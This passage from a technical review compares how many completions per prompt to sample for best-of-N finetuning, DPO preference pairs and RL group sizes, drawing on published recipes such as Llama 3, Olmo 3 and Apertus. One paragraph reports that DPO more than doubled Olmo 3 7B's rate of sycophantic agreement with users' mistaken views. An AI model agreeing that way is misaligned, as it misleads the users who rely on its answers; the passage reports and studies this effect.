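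In tests on summarization and dialogue, RSO scored higher than DPO trained directly on the human pairs and higher than SLiC, an earlier method that samples its pairs from the starting policy. This held whether the scores came from a separate reward model, language-model judges or human raters. The tests used a 770-million-parameter policy and an 11-billion-parameter reward model that agreed with about 73% of human preferences in summarization and 70% in dialogue.

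RSO discards seven of every eight completions, so it makes sense only where generation takes fairly little compute. A small β also risks pairing two nearly equal completions. Xiao and colleagues got their worst results from such pairs, although none of their 84 policies at N = 200 was worse than its starting point.

### More completions or more prompts

For a fixed total number of completions, a larger N means fewer prompts. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* gives a rough measure of what more prompts add. It compares policies trained with N = 5 on all of UltraFeedback's 61,000 prompts and on a random 30% of them.

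| Policy and benchmark | Random 30% of prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Arena-Hard | 34.1% | 38.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 27.9% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Arena-Hard | 20.2% | 21.2% |

More than tripling the number of prompts added about a point in three of the four comparisons and nearly five points in the other. Xiao and colleagues gained 1.7 points by raising the number of completions per prompt from 5 to 20, using a different policy. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The results suggest that beyond about 18,000 prompts with five completions each, neither more prompts nor more completions adds much on general chat benchmarks. New prompts should help more when they cover a subject the existing ones miss.

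The evidence is more detailed for reward-model training data. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, Hou and colleagues got better results from adding questions than from adding solutions to each question. Pukdee and colleagues measured the trade-off between labels and completions.

Their analysis shows how much clearer the difference within each best-of-N pair becomes as N grows. Suppose one completion beats a share $F_1$ of the policy's output and another beats a smaller share $F_2$. If the rejected completion is an independent random draw and no single text is common, the reward model learns a score difference of about

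$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F_1}{F_2}.$$

Between a completion that beats 90% of the output and one that beats 80%, the difference is 0.12 at N = 2 and 1.8 at N = 16. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one wins 53% of the time at N = 2 and 85% at N = 16. The larger difference at N = 16 is easier to learn from a few pairs.

The range of comparisons narrows at the same time. The best of two completions falls below the 80th percentile 64% of the time, but the best of 16 does so only 3% of the time. The reward model then has to learn how to order two middling completions from how each compares with excellent ones. If the rejected completion is the worst of N, the pairs increasingly all compare one of the best completions with one of the worst.

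In a simulation, larger N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues then trained reward models on completions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a Skywork reward model to supply the true preferences. Larger N again helped when there were few pairs, but with more pairs small N only matched it and never beat it. Two of the datasets reached the same accuracy.

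| Dataset | Completions generated | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| N = 16 | 32,768 | 2,048 |
| N = 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 |

The N = 2 dataset needs half as many completions as the N = 16 dataset but four times as many labeled pairs, so a large N is better when labels are scarce and a small N is better when generation is scarce. If picking the best of 16 cost the same as choosing between two, N = 16 would be cheaper whenever one label costs more than about 2.7 completions, and a human label at $2.50 costs far more than that.

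However, picking the best of 16 takes more work than choosing between two. Pukdee and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament and count at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, or four for N = 16, but four is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes the 15 comparisons counted earlier. An annotator would therefore make 30,720 comparisons for the N = 16 dataset, against 8,192 for the N = 2 dataset. The larger N saves human effort only if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as long as comparing two. That may be true of images, which Pukdee and colleagues mention, but probably not of 700-token answers.

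When a reward model does the labeling, the N = 2 dataset takes half as much compute to generate and score, but the developer needs four times as many prompts. Pukdee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds when the pairs are used to train a policy.

They also tested which completions to include in the sample, with N fixed at 4. For safety data, including more low-scoring completions improved accuracy, while more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. They attribute this to the test, in which the reward model must separate harmful completions from acceptable ones. More high-scoring completions also reduced accuracy on school mathematics, a checkable task. A reward model meant to catch bad answers therefore needs enough weak answers in its training data, and a very strong policy may not produce enough of them.

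### Hard prompts in DPO

So far every prompt has received the same number of completions. It seems natural to give harder prompts more, since the policy seldom answers them well. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* tested this idea, measuring a prompt's difficulty by the average reward-model score of ten completions.

That measure compares scores across prompts, so it could partly reflect how the reward model scores different topics. But when GPT-4o independently rated the difficulty of 800 prompts, the two groupings agreed in more than 85% of cases.

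The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the hardest quarter of the prompts or on an equal number of easier ones.

| Policy | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still improved all three policies, but they helped the two weaker ones less than easy prompts did. Those two did slightly better without the hardest quarter of prompts. Training on only the easiest 30% raised Tulu's win rate from 34.4% to 38.9% and Mistral's from 29.2% to 31.4%, with smaller gains on Arena-Hard. The gain in Tulu's win rate is probably overstated, because 30% was the best of the shares tried on that same benchmark.

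More completions did not help with the hard prompts. For Tulu, the researchers picked the chosen completion from 20 samples instead of five on the most difficult prompts. In two versions, the policy scored 33.6% and 33.2%, compared with 34.4% when every prompt had five. Taking the chosen completions from Llama 3 70B Instruct gave 34.4% and 26.1%. The researchers conclude that the policy's ability, not the quality of the chosen completions, limits performance.

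These results support dropping some hard prompts when the policy is weak, but not for every purpose. AlpacaEval 2 measures general chat quality, so it may not show what a policy loses on difficult subjects. Dropping prompts also saves compute mostly in finetuning, because the developer still has to sample completions to every prompt before ranking the prompts. Reusing an earlier ranking from another policy could avoid some of that sampling, since the rankings for two policies had a correlation of about 0.68.

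### Harder problems with checkable answers

The case for extra attempts is clearer when each completion is simply right or wrong. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. After k attempts, one more raises the chance of having solved it by

$$p\,(1-p)^k,$$

which is largest when p = 1/(k+1). The table gives this increase in percentage points.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Gain from the 5th attempt | Gain from the 17th |
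|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 | under 0.1 |
| 20% | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| 6% | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

An extra attempt helps most on a problem of intermediate difficulty, and this level of difficulty rises as the budget grows. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, used stored answers to mathematics and programming problems to test rules that give harder problems more attempts. With an average of 16 attempts per problem, the best such rule captured at least half of the possible gain on problem sets that the model solved fairly often. On sets that the model mostly failed, it captured at most 13%, even when the rule used the true success rates.

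The average number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate roughly indicates whether the rule will work. The rule worked well when this product was 4 or more and failed when it was 1.5 or less. With N = 4, a success rate of 30% gives a product of only 1.2, so developers with small budgets should not assume that giving harder problems more attempts will help.

When a program can check the answers, attempts can stop at the first correct one. Bae found that, under this rule, cycling through the unsolved problems was hard to beat without good information about each problem. Success rates from a related model's earlier runs provided that information, and using them raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts per problem from 14% to 27% in the best case. Most of the reward models in the study could not replace the checker. On difficult science questions, nine of them separated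 right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Preference pairs need a wrong completion as well as a right one, so extra completions can be useful on easy problems too. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, four completions include both kinds 34% of the time, and sixteen do so 81% of the time. Pairs take longer to find on a problem it solves 1% of the time, where the figures are 4% and 15%.

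### Unequal budgets for open-ended prompts

For essays and explanations, the best number of completions for a prompt depends on how much their quality varies, not on the prompt's difficulty. In the normal model, the gain from one more completion is proportional to the spread in quality. Suppose half the prompts have three times the spread of the other half, and the reward model is equally accurate on both. Giving the varied prompts 12 completions and the others four raises the total gain by about 4% over giving every prompt eight. Matching that gain with a uniform number would take about nine completions per prompt, so varying the number saves roughly 11% of the completions.

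Tests of adaptive budgets for answering users have found savings of a similar size. Bae reports that Damani and colleagues saved up to 10% on a full set of chat prompts, and 25% to 40% only on a subset of prompts with the most and the least varied scores. Another study, AdaBoN, found that allocating completions in proportion to the variance of the scores worked about as well as giving every prompt the same number.

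In practice, the developer also has to estimate the spread. An estimate from four completions is typically off by around 40%, and it includes the reward model's errors because it is based on scores. Prompts that confuse the reward model could therefore receive the most completions. Saving compute is easier when the spread is small. If the first four completions to a prompt are nearly identical, the developer can stop there and use the remaining budget for a new prompt.

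## Sample budgets in published training recipes

Recipes that finetune on the best completion usually sample more completions per prompt than recipes that build preference pairs. The table below starts with two early systems that used best-of-N without finetuning on the selected completions. OpenAI used best-of-N to answer questions with WebGPT, its web-browsing model. Anthropic used it with its 2022 assistant to produce answers for annotators to compare.

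RSO, RS-DPO, SimPO and LLM-jp-4 appeared in earlier sections. RLHFlow is an open recipe that repeats DPO over several rounds. Tulu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The newest rows come from *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the institute's later models, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open Swiss models.

| Recipe | N | Who wrote the completions | Scorer | What was kept | Use |
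|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (2021) | 64 for the largest model | Policy, 175B | Reward model | Highest | Answering questions |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Usually 16 | Policy, 52B | Reward model, 52B | Highest | Answers for annotators |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Not disclosed | Policy, 70B only | Helpfulness and safety reward models | Highest | Finetuning, later also PPO |
| RSO (2023) | 64 | Policy, 770M | Reward model, 11B | Eight, then paired | Preference pairs |
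| RS-DPO (2024) | 16 | Policy, 7B | Reward model, 6.9B | Every pair with a large score gap | DPO |
| SimPO (2024) | 5 | Policy, 8B | ArmoRM, 8B | Highest and lowest | SimPO |
| RLHFlow (2024) | 8 | Policy, 8B | Reward model, 8B | Highest and lowest | DPO in rounds |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Typically 10 to 30 | Latest or best specialized policy | Reward model | Highest | Finetuning |
| Tulu 3 (2024) | 4 | Pool of models, including the policy | GPT-4o | Highest and a lower-rated one | DPO |
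| *Olmo 3*, two-model pairs | 2 | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None | Both | DPO |
| *Olmo 3*, judged pairs | Several | Pool of models, always including weak ones | GPT-4.1 | Best and worst | DPO |
| *Olmo 3*, programming | Up to 16 | QwQ-32B | Test cases | Every completion that passes | Finetuning |
| LLM-jp-4 (2026) | 4 | Policy | gpt-oss-120b | Highest and lowest | Preference pairs |
| *Apertus 1.5* | 12 at 8B, 8 at 70B | Policy during training | Automatic scores | Highest and lowest | Online DPO |

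Most of the recipes for preference pairs use 4 to 8 completions per prompt. RS-DPO and the smaller Apertus model use more, and RSO generates 64 but discards most of them before pairing.

### The range of 10 to 30

The often-quoted range of 10 to 30 completions for rejection sampling comes from Llama 3's developers, who give it as their typical range. Lambert writes that successful implementations have used "10 to 30 or more" but cites no source. Both figures may come from the same recipe, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

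In the normal model, $m_N$ rises from 1.54 at N = 10 to 2.04 at N = 30, so the top of the range takes three times as many completions per prompt as the bottom and gives about a third more gain. Lambert warns that too few completions make training biased or noisy, but he gives no threshold.

Llama 3's developers repeated the process for six rounds. They usually sampled from the best chat model of the previous round, but for some prompts they used the model that was best at a particular skill, such as programming. They then used their reward model to pick one completion per prompt.

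After selecting the best of N completions for each prompt, the Llama 3 developers filtered the finetuning data again. They kept examples that either had a reward-model score in the top quarter of the data or received the maximum grade from a Llama model acting as judge. The two tests often disagreed, and combining them this way worked best on the developers' internal test set. With the reward-model test alone, a recipe with N = 20 would have generated 80 completions for every one it kept. A recipe can therefore be more selective than one in N.

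For DPO, the same developers collected only two completions per prompt, each from a different model, and had annotators choose between them. Annotators sometimes edited the preferred completion, producing a third, better version. Using so few completions makes sense here because people do the judging.

### Llama 2 and sampling from the largest model

Touvron and colleagues sampled K completions per prompt for Llama 2 but do not give a value for K. Their curves of reward-model scores run to 100 completions, but this is not evidence that they used 100 for training. Some secondary accounts give a figure of 70, which may come from confusion with the model's 70 billion parameters.

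Llama 2 generated completions only with the 70B model and finetuned the smaller models on the same completions, those its reward model scored highest. Estimated from parameter counts, sampling the same number of completions separately from each of the 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B models would have taken about 1.8 times as much compute for generation.

The smaller models may also have learned from better text. If the 70B model's average completion is 1.5 standard deviations better than the 7B model's, one completion from the large model is, on average, as good as the best of nine or ten from the small one, even if a perfect scorer picks the best. But the smaller models then imitate text they would not have written. Touvron and colleagues leave the effect of this to future work, so the recipe doesn't show whether a small model learns better from shared completions or from its own.

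The developers' experience suggests that the best completions from earlier rounds are worth keeping. At first, each round used only completions from the previous round's model. The third version improved overall but got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines. The developers then added the best completions from all earlier rounds and report considerable improvement, though they give no figures. Anyone who samples in rounds can take the same precaution without generating more completions.

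Up to the fourth version, the developers used only rejection sampling. After that, they also ran PPO on the finetuned model. PPO generated one completion per prompt before each update, while rejection sampling generated many from a fixed model.

### Why preference pairs need fewer completions

Preference pairs benefit from both the highest- and lowest-scoring completions. With five completions per prompt, these scores are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart. A developer would need about 64 completions to find one that far above the average score. When finetuning uses only the highest-scoring completion, sampling more can improve the data only by finding a better one, so the case for a larger sample is stronger than it is for preference pairs.

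The usual rule of pairing the best completion with the worst can also give poorer results when N is large, as Xiao and colleagues found with several hundred completions per prompt. A recipe that keeps five completions can use that rule and avoid the problem.

For its online DPO, which samples from the policy as it trains, *Apertus 1.5* used 12 completions per prompt for the 8B model and 8 for the 70B model, because generating with the larger model took more compute. In the normal model, going from 12 completions to 8 reduces the score gap by about 13% and the number of completions by a third. Generating 8 completions with the 70B model still takes almost six times as many operations as generating 12 with the 8B model.

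Some of the clustering is probably due to convention. SimPO's published results use N = 5, and later studies, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, use the same number for comparison. Keeping N fixed makes it easier to compare training losses, but many papers that use five completions therefore add no new evidence about whether five is the right number.

The original *Apertus* (2025) used Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which scores a completion by where its reward ranks among reference completions to the same prompt. For a completion near the middle, the typical error in that rank falls from about 18 percentage points with 8 reference completions to 9 with 32. QRPO uses the extra completions to estimate a rank, so the number that suits it is not a guide to N for DPO. The developers found that QRPO and DPO gave similar results at 8B, while QRPO did better at 70B.

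### Replacing the scorer with two unequal models

Nearly half of the preference data for Olmo 3's instruction-following models consists of the two-model pairs described in the first section (Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B). *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 of these pairs, 125,000 pairs from a GPT judge, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

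By parameter count, generating a two-model pair takes about as much compute as generating four completions with an 8B policy, and the pair needs no scoring. At the speeds assumed earlier, scoring the four completions with an 8B reward model would add almost 50% to the compute used to generate them.

*Olmo 3* tests whether the contrast between chosen and rejected completions itself helps, and finds that completions can be useful as the chosen half of a pair even when imitating them makes the model worse. The 7B reasoning model it started from averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Further finetuning on Qwen3 32B completions lowered that average to 64.5. Using DPO instead, to prefer those same completions over the weak model's, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

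For the non-reasoning model, they compared several sources of pairs.

| Training data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before DPO) | 51.9 |
| Preference data from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst completion rejected | 57.4 |
| Two-model pairs only | 57.6 |
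| Two-model and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Upgrading the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and replacing the models that wrote the completions gave no improvement over the old data. The developers suspect that the newer models were all so good that the chosen and rejected completions hardly differed in quality. Adding weak models and using the worst completion as the rejected one raised the average score by two points. This suggests checking how much the completions in each pair differ before switching to a stronger judge or generating more completions.

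The mixture of sources in the last row beats two-model pairs, but about 70% of its lead comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so the row is weaker evidence for mixing sources than it appears. The mixture was also better on most of the other benchmarks, by smaller amounts.

Xiao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the advice to reject the worst completion because the samples differ. The worst of a few completions from several models is often an ordinary answer from a weak model, while the worst of 400 from one policy is something that policy almost never writes.

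How well two-model pairs work depends on the policy. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested five fixed pairs of models on Qwen2 1.5B Instruct, using the prompts from OLMo 2's preference data. The resulting datasets raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 0.15 to 1.32 points. The pair used for Olmo 3, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, raised it by only 0.17. OLMo 2's original preference data, which draws on many models and a judge, raised it by 3.18.

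In Olmo 3 7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user's mistaken view) more than doubled after DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* attributes more of this increase to the two-model pairs than to the judged pairs, because training only on judged pairs led to a lower rate. Both kinds of pairs also favored longer completions. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen completion was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The Olmo 3 developers therefore kept only chat pairs whose completions differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

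### More attempts when answers are checkable

For programming data, Olmo 3 sampled up to 16 completions per prompt from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, ran test cases on each, and kept every completion that passed. If 30% pass, 16 completions produce nearly five training examples, while best-of-16 would keep only one. The share of completions kept stays at 30% however many are sampled.

GPT-4.1 wrote the test cases, so some wrong programs could pass. If developers keep every program that passes, generating more programs per prompt doesn't raise the expected share of wrong ones. If a fifth are wrong at N = 4, a fifth will on average be wrong at N = 16. Best-of-N selection, by contrast, can choose flawed responses more often as N grows. A large N is therefore safer when developers keep everything that passes, although the tests' errors remain and easy prompts contribute more examples than hard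 ones.

With a checker, a developer can also have the model repair a failed attempt instead of sampling a new one. Training Llama 3 405B on its own programming data did not help at first and could make it worse. The developers then ran the model's programs, returned the error messages and asked it to revise. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The developers used this method to make about a million programming dialogues.

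Strict filtering can still remove the most useful prompts. When Llama 3's developers kept only code that received full marks from a model judge, benchmark results initially fell, mainly because the filter removed examples with difficult prompts. Results recovered after the developers revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. A developer who sees few accepted completions on difficult prompts may need to generate or revise more completions for those prompts, even if the dataset is already large enough.

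### Group size in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, papers often report a *group size*, the number of completions to one prompt that the policy writes for a single update. It looks like N, but the training method does not select a winner. In GRPO, each completion is compared with the average of its group. *Olmo 3* uses the difference

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

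where $r_i$ is the reward of completion i and G is the group size. If two of eight completions are correct and correct answers earn 1, the average is 0.25. The two correct completions get +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25, and all eight affect the update.

The group is large enough to be useful if it gives a reasonable estimate of the average reward and contains completions with different rewards. The typical error in the average is 0.35 standard deviations with eight completions and 0.18 with 32. If all completions get the same reward, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The next table extends the earlier calculation of how often a sample contains both right and wrong answers.

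| Chance that one completion is right | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

Sampling more completions per prompt helps most on hard problems, but a fixed number of completions then covers fewer prompts. A total of 256 completions covers 32 prompts in groups of eight, or eight prompts in groups of 32. If each completion has a 10% chance of success, about 18 prompts would have both successes and failures with groups of eight, compared with about eight with groups of 32.

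Current systems use different group sizes. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and search, and *Tmax* (2026) describes a recipe for models that work in a terminal. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trains models to find the right element on a screen.

| System | Group size | Prompts per update |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, four training runs | 8 | 32 to 128 |
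| *ZGCM-1*, smaller setting | 16 | 24 |
| *ZGCM-1*, larger setting | 8 | 384 |
| *Tmax* | 32 | 8 |
| *Grounding Computer Use Agents* | 8 | – |

Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron report (2025) gives a group size of 16 completions per prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) recommends many completions per prompt but does not give a number.

A small group size can still require a large budget, because the policy generates new groups at every update. Olmo 3's 7B reasoning model went through 1,400 reinforcement learning (RL) updates, each with 64 prompts and eight completions per prompt, for a total of about 717,000 completions of up to 32,768 tokens. Its DPO stage used 150,000 pairs, or 300,000 completions. The developers estimate that generation during RL took about 14 times as much compute as training for the 7B model and five times as much for the 32B model.

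Before training the 7B reasoning model, they also generated eight completions per prompt to estimate difficulty. They removed prompts that were too easy, meaning the model solved them more than 62.5% of the time. This is another completion count that has little to do with best-of-N.

### Which budgets have been tested

Llama 3 reports a range of 10 to 30 completions per prompt but does not compare different values. Llama 2's reward curves do not show the effect of finetuning on the highest-scoring completions. *Apertus 1.5* uses fewer completions at 70B than at 8B because of the compute needed to generate them, but this does not explain the choice of 12 as a starting point.

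RS-DPO's experiments compare selection rules and score thresholds at 16 completions per prompt, so they support its selection rule more than its choice of 16. The best direct evidence on the number of completions for DPO is still the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, which supports about five per prompt when the highest-scoring completion is paired with the lowest-scoring one.

The Olmo 3 developers tested different numbers of pairs instead. With two-model data, results on AlpacaEval and on the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data either didn't help or made them worse. Results on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems kept improving for longer. The developers therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate. A developer with 100,000 pairs for general chat should test a smaller subset before generating more.

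Group sizes have more experimental support, although the results depend on what the researchers measured. *Grounding Computer Use Agents* compared three group sizes on a 3B model trained with about 5,000 examples.

| Group size | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 63.4% |
| 8 | 63.3% |
| 32 | 63.5% |

Groups of 32 completions had the highest average, but they beat groups of four by only 0.1 points while using eight times as many. The researchers judged that gain too small to justify the extra compute and training time. They chose groups of eight over groups of four because they expected four to make updates unstable and because other recent work used eight.

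*R³L* (2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 completions per prompt for four training methods on a 1.5B model. Larger groups gave diminishing returns for all four methods, and the researchers call 8 "a practical sweet spot". Hou and colleagues likewise found only small gains beyond 8 with PPO.

*Tmax* compared groups of 8 and 32 completions per prompt, with a total of 256 completions per update in both cases. The larger groups did more to prevent training from collapsing, even though each update covered only a quarter as many prompts. These early runs used DPPO, which the developers had found more stable than GRPO, and their setup differed slightly from that of the final runs. The result supports trying larger groups when training on long tasks is unstable. It offers little guidance on how many completions to score for a DPO dataset, where the samples are fixed before training begins.
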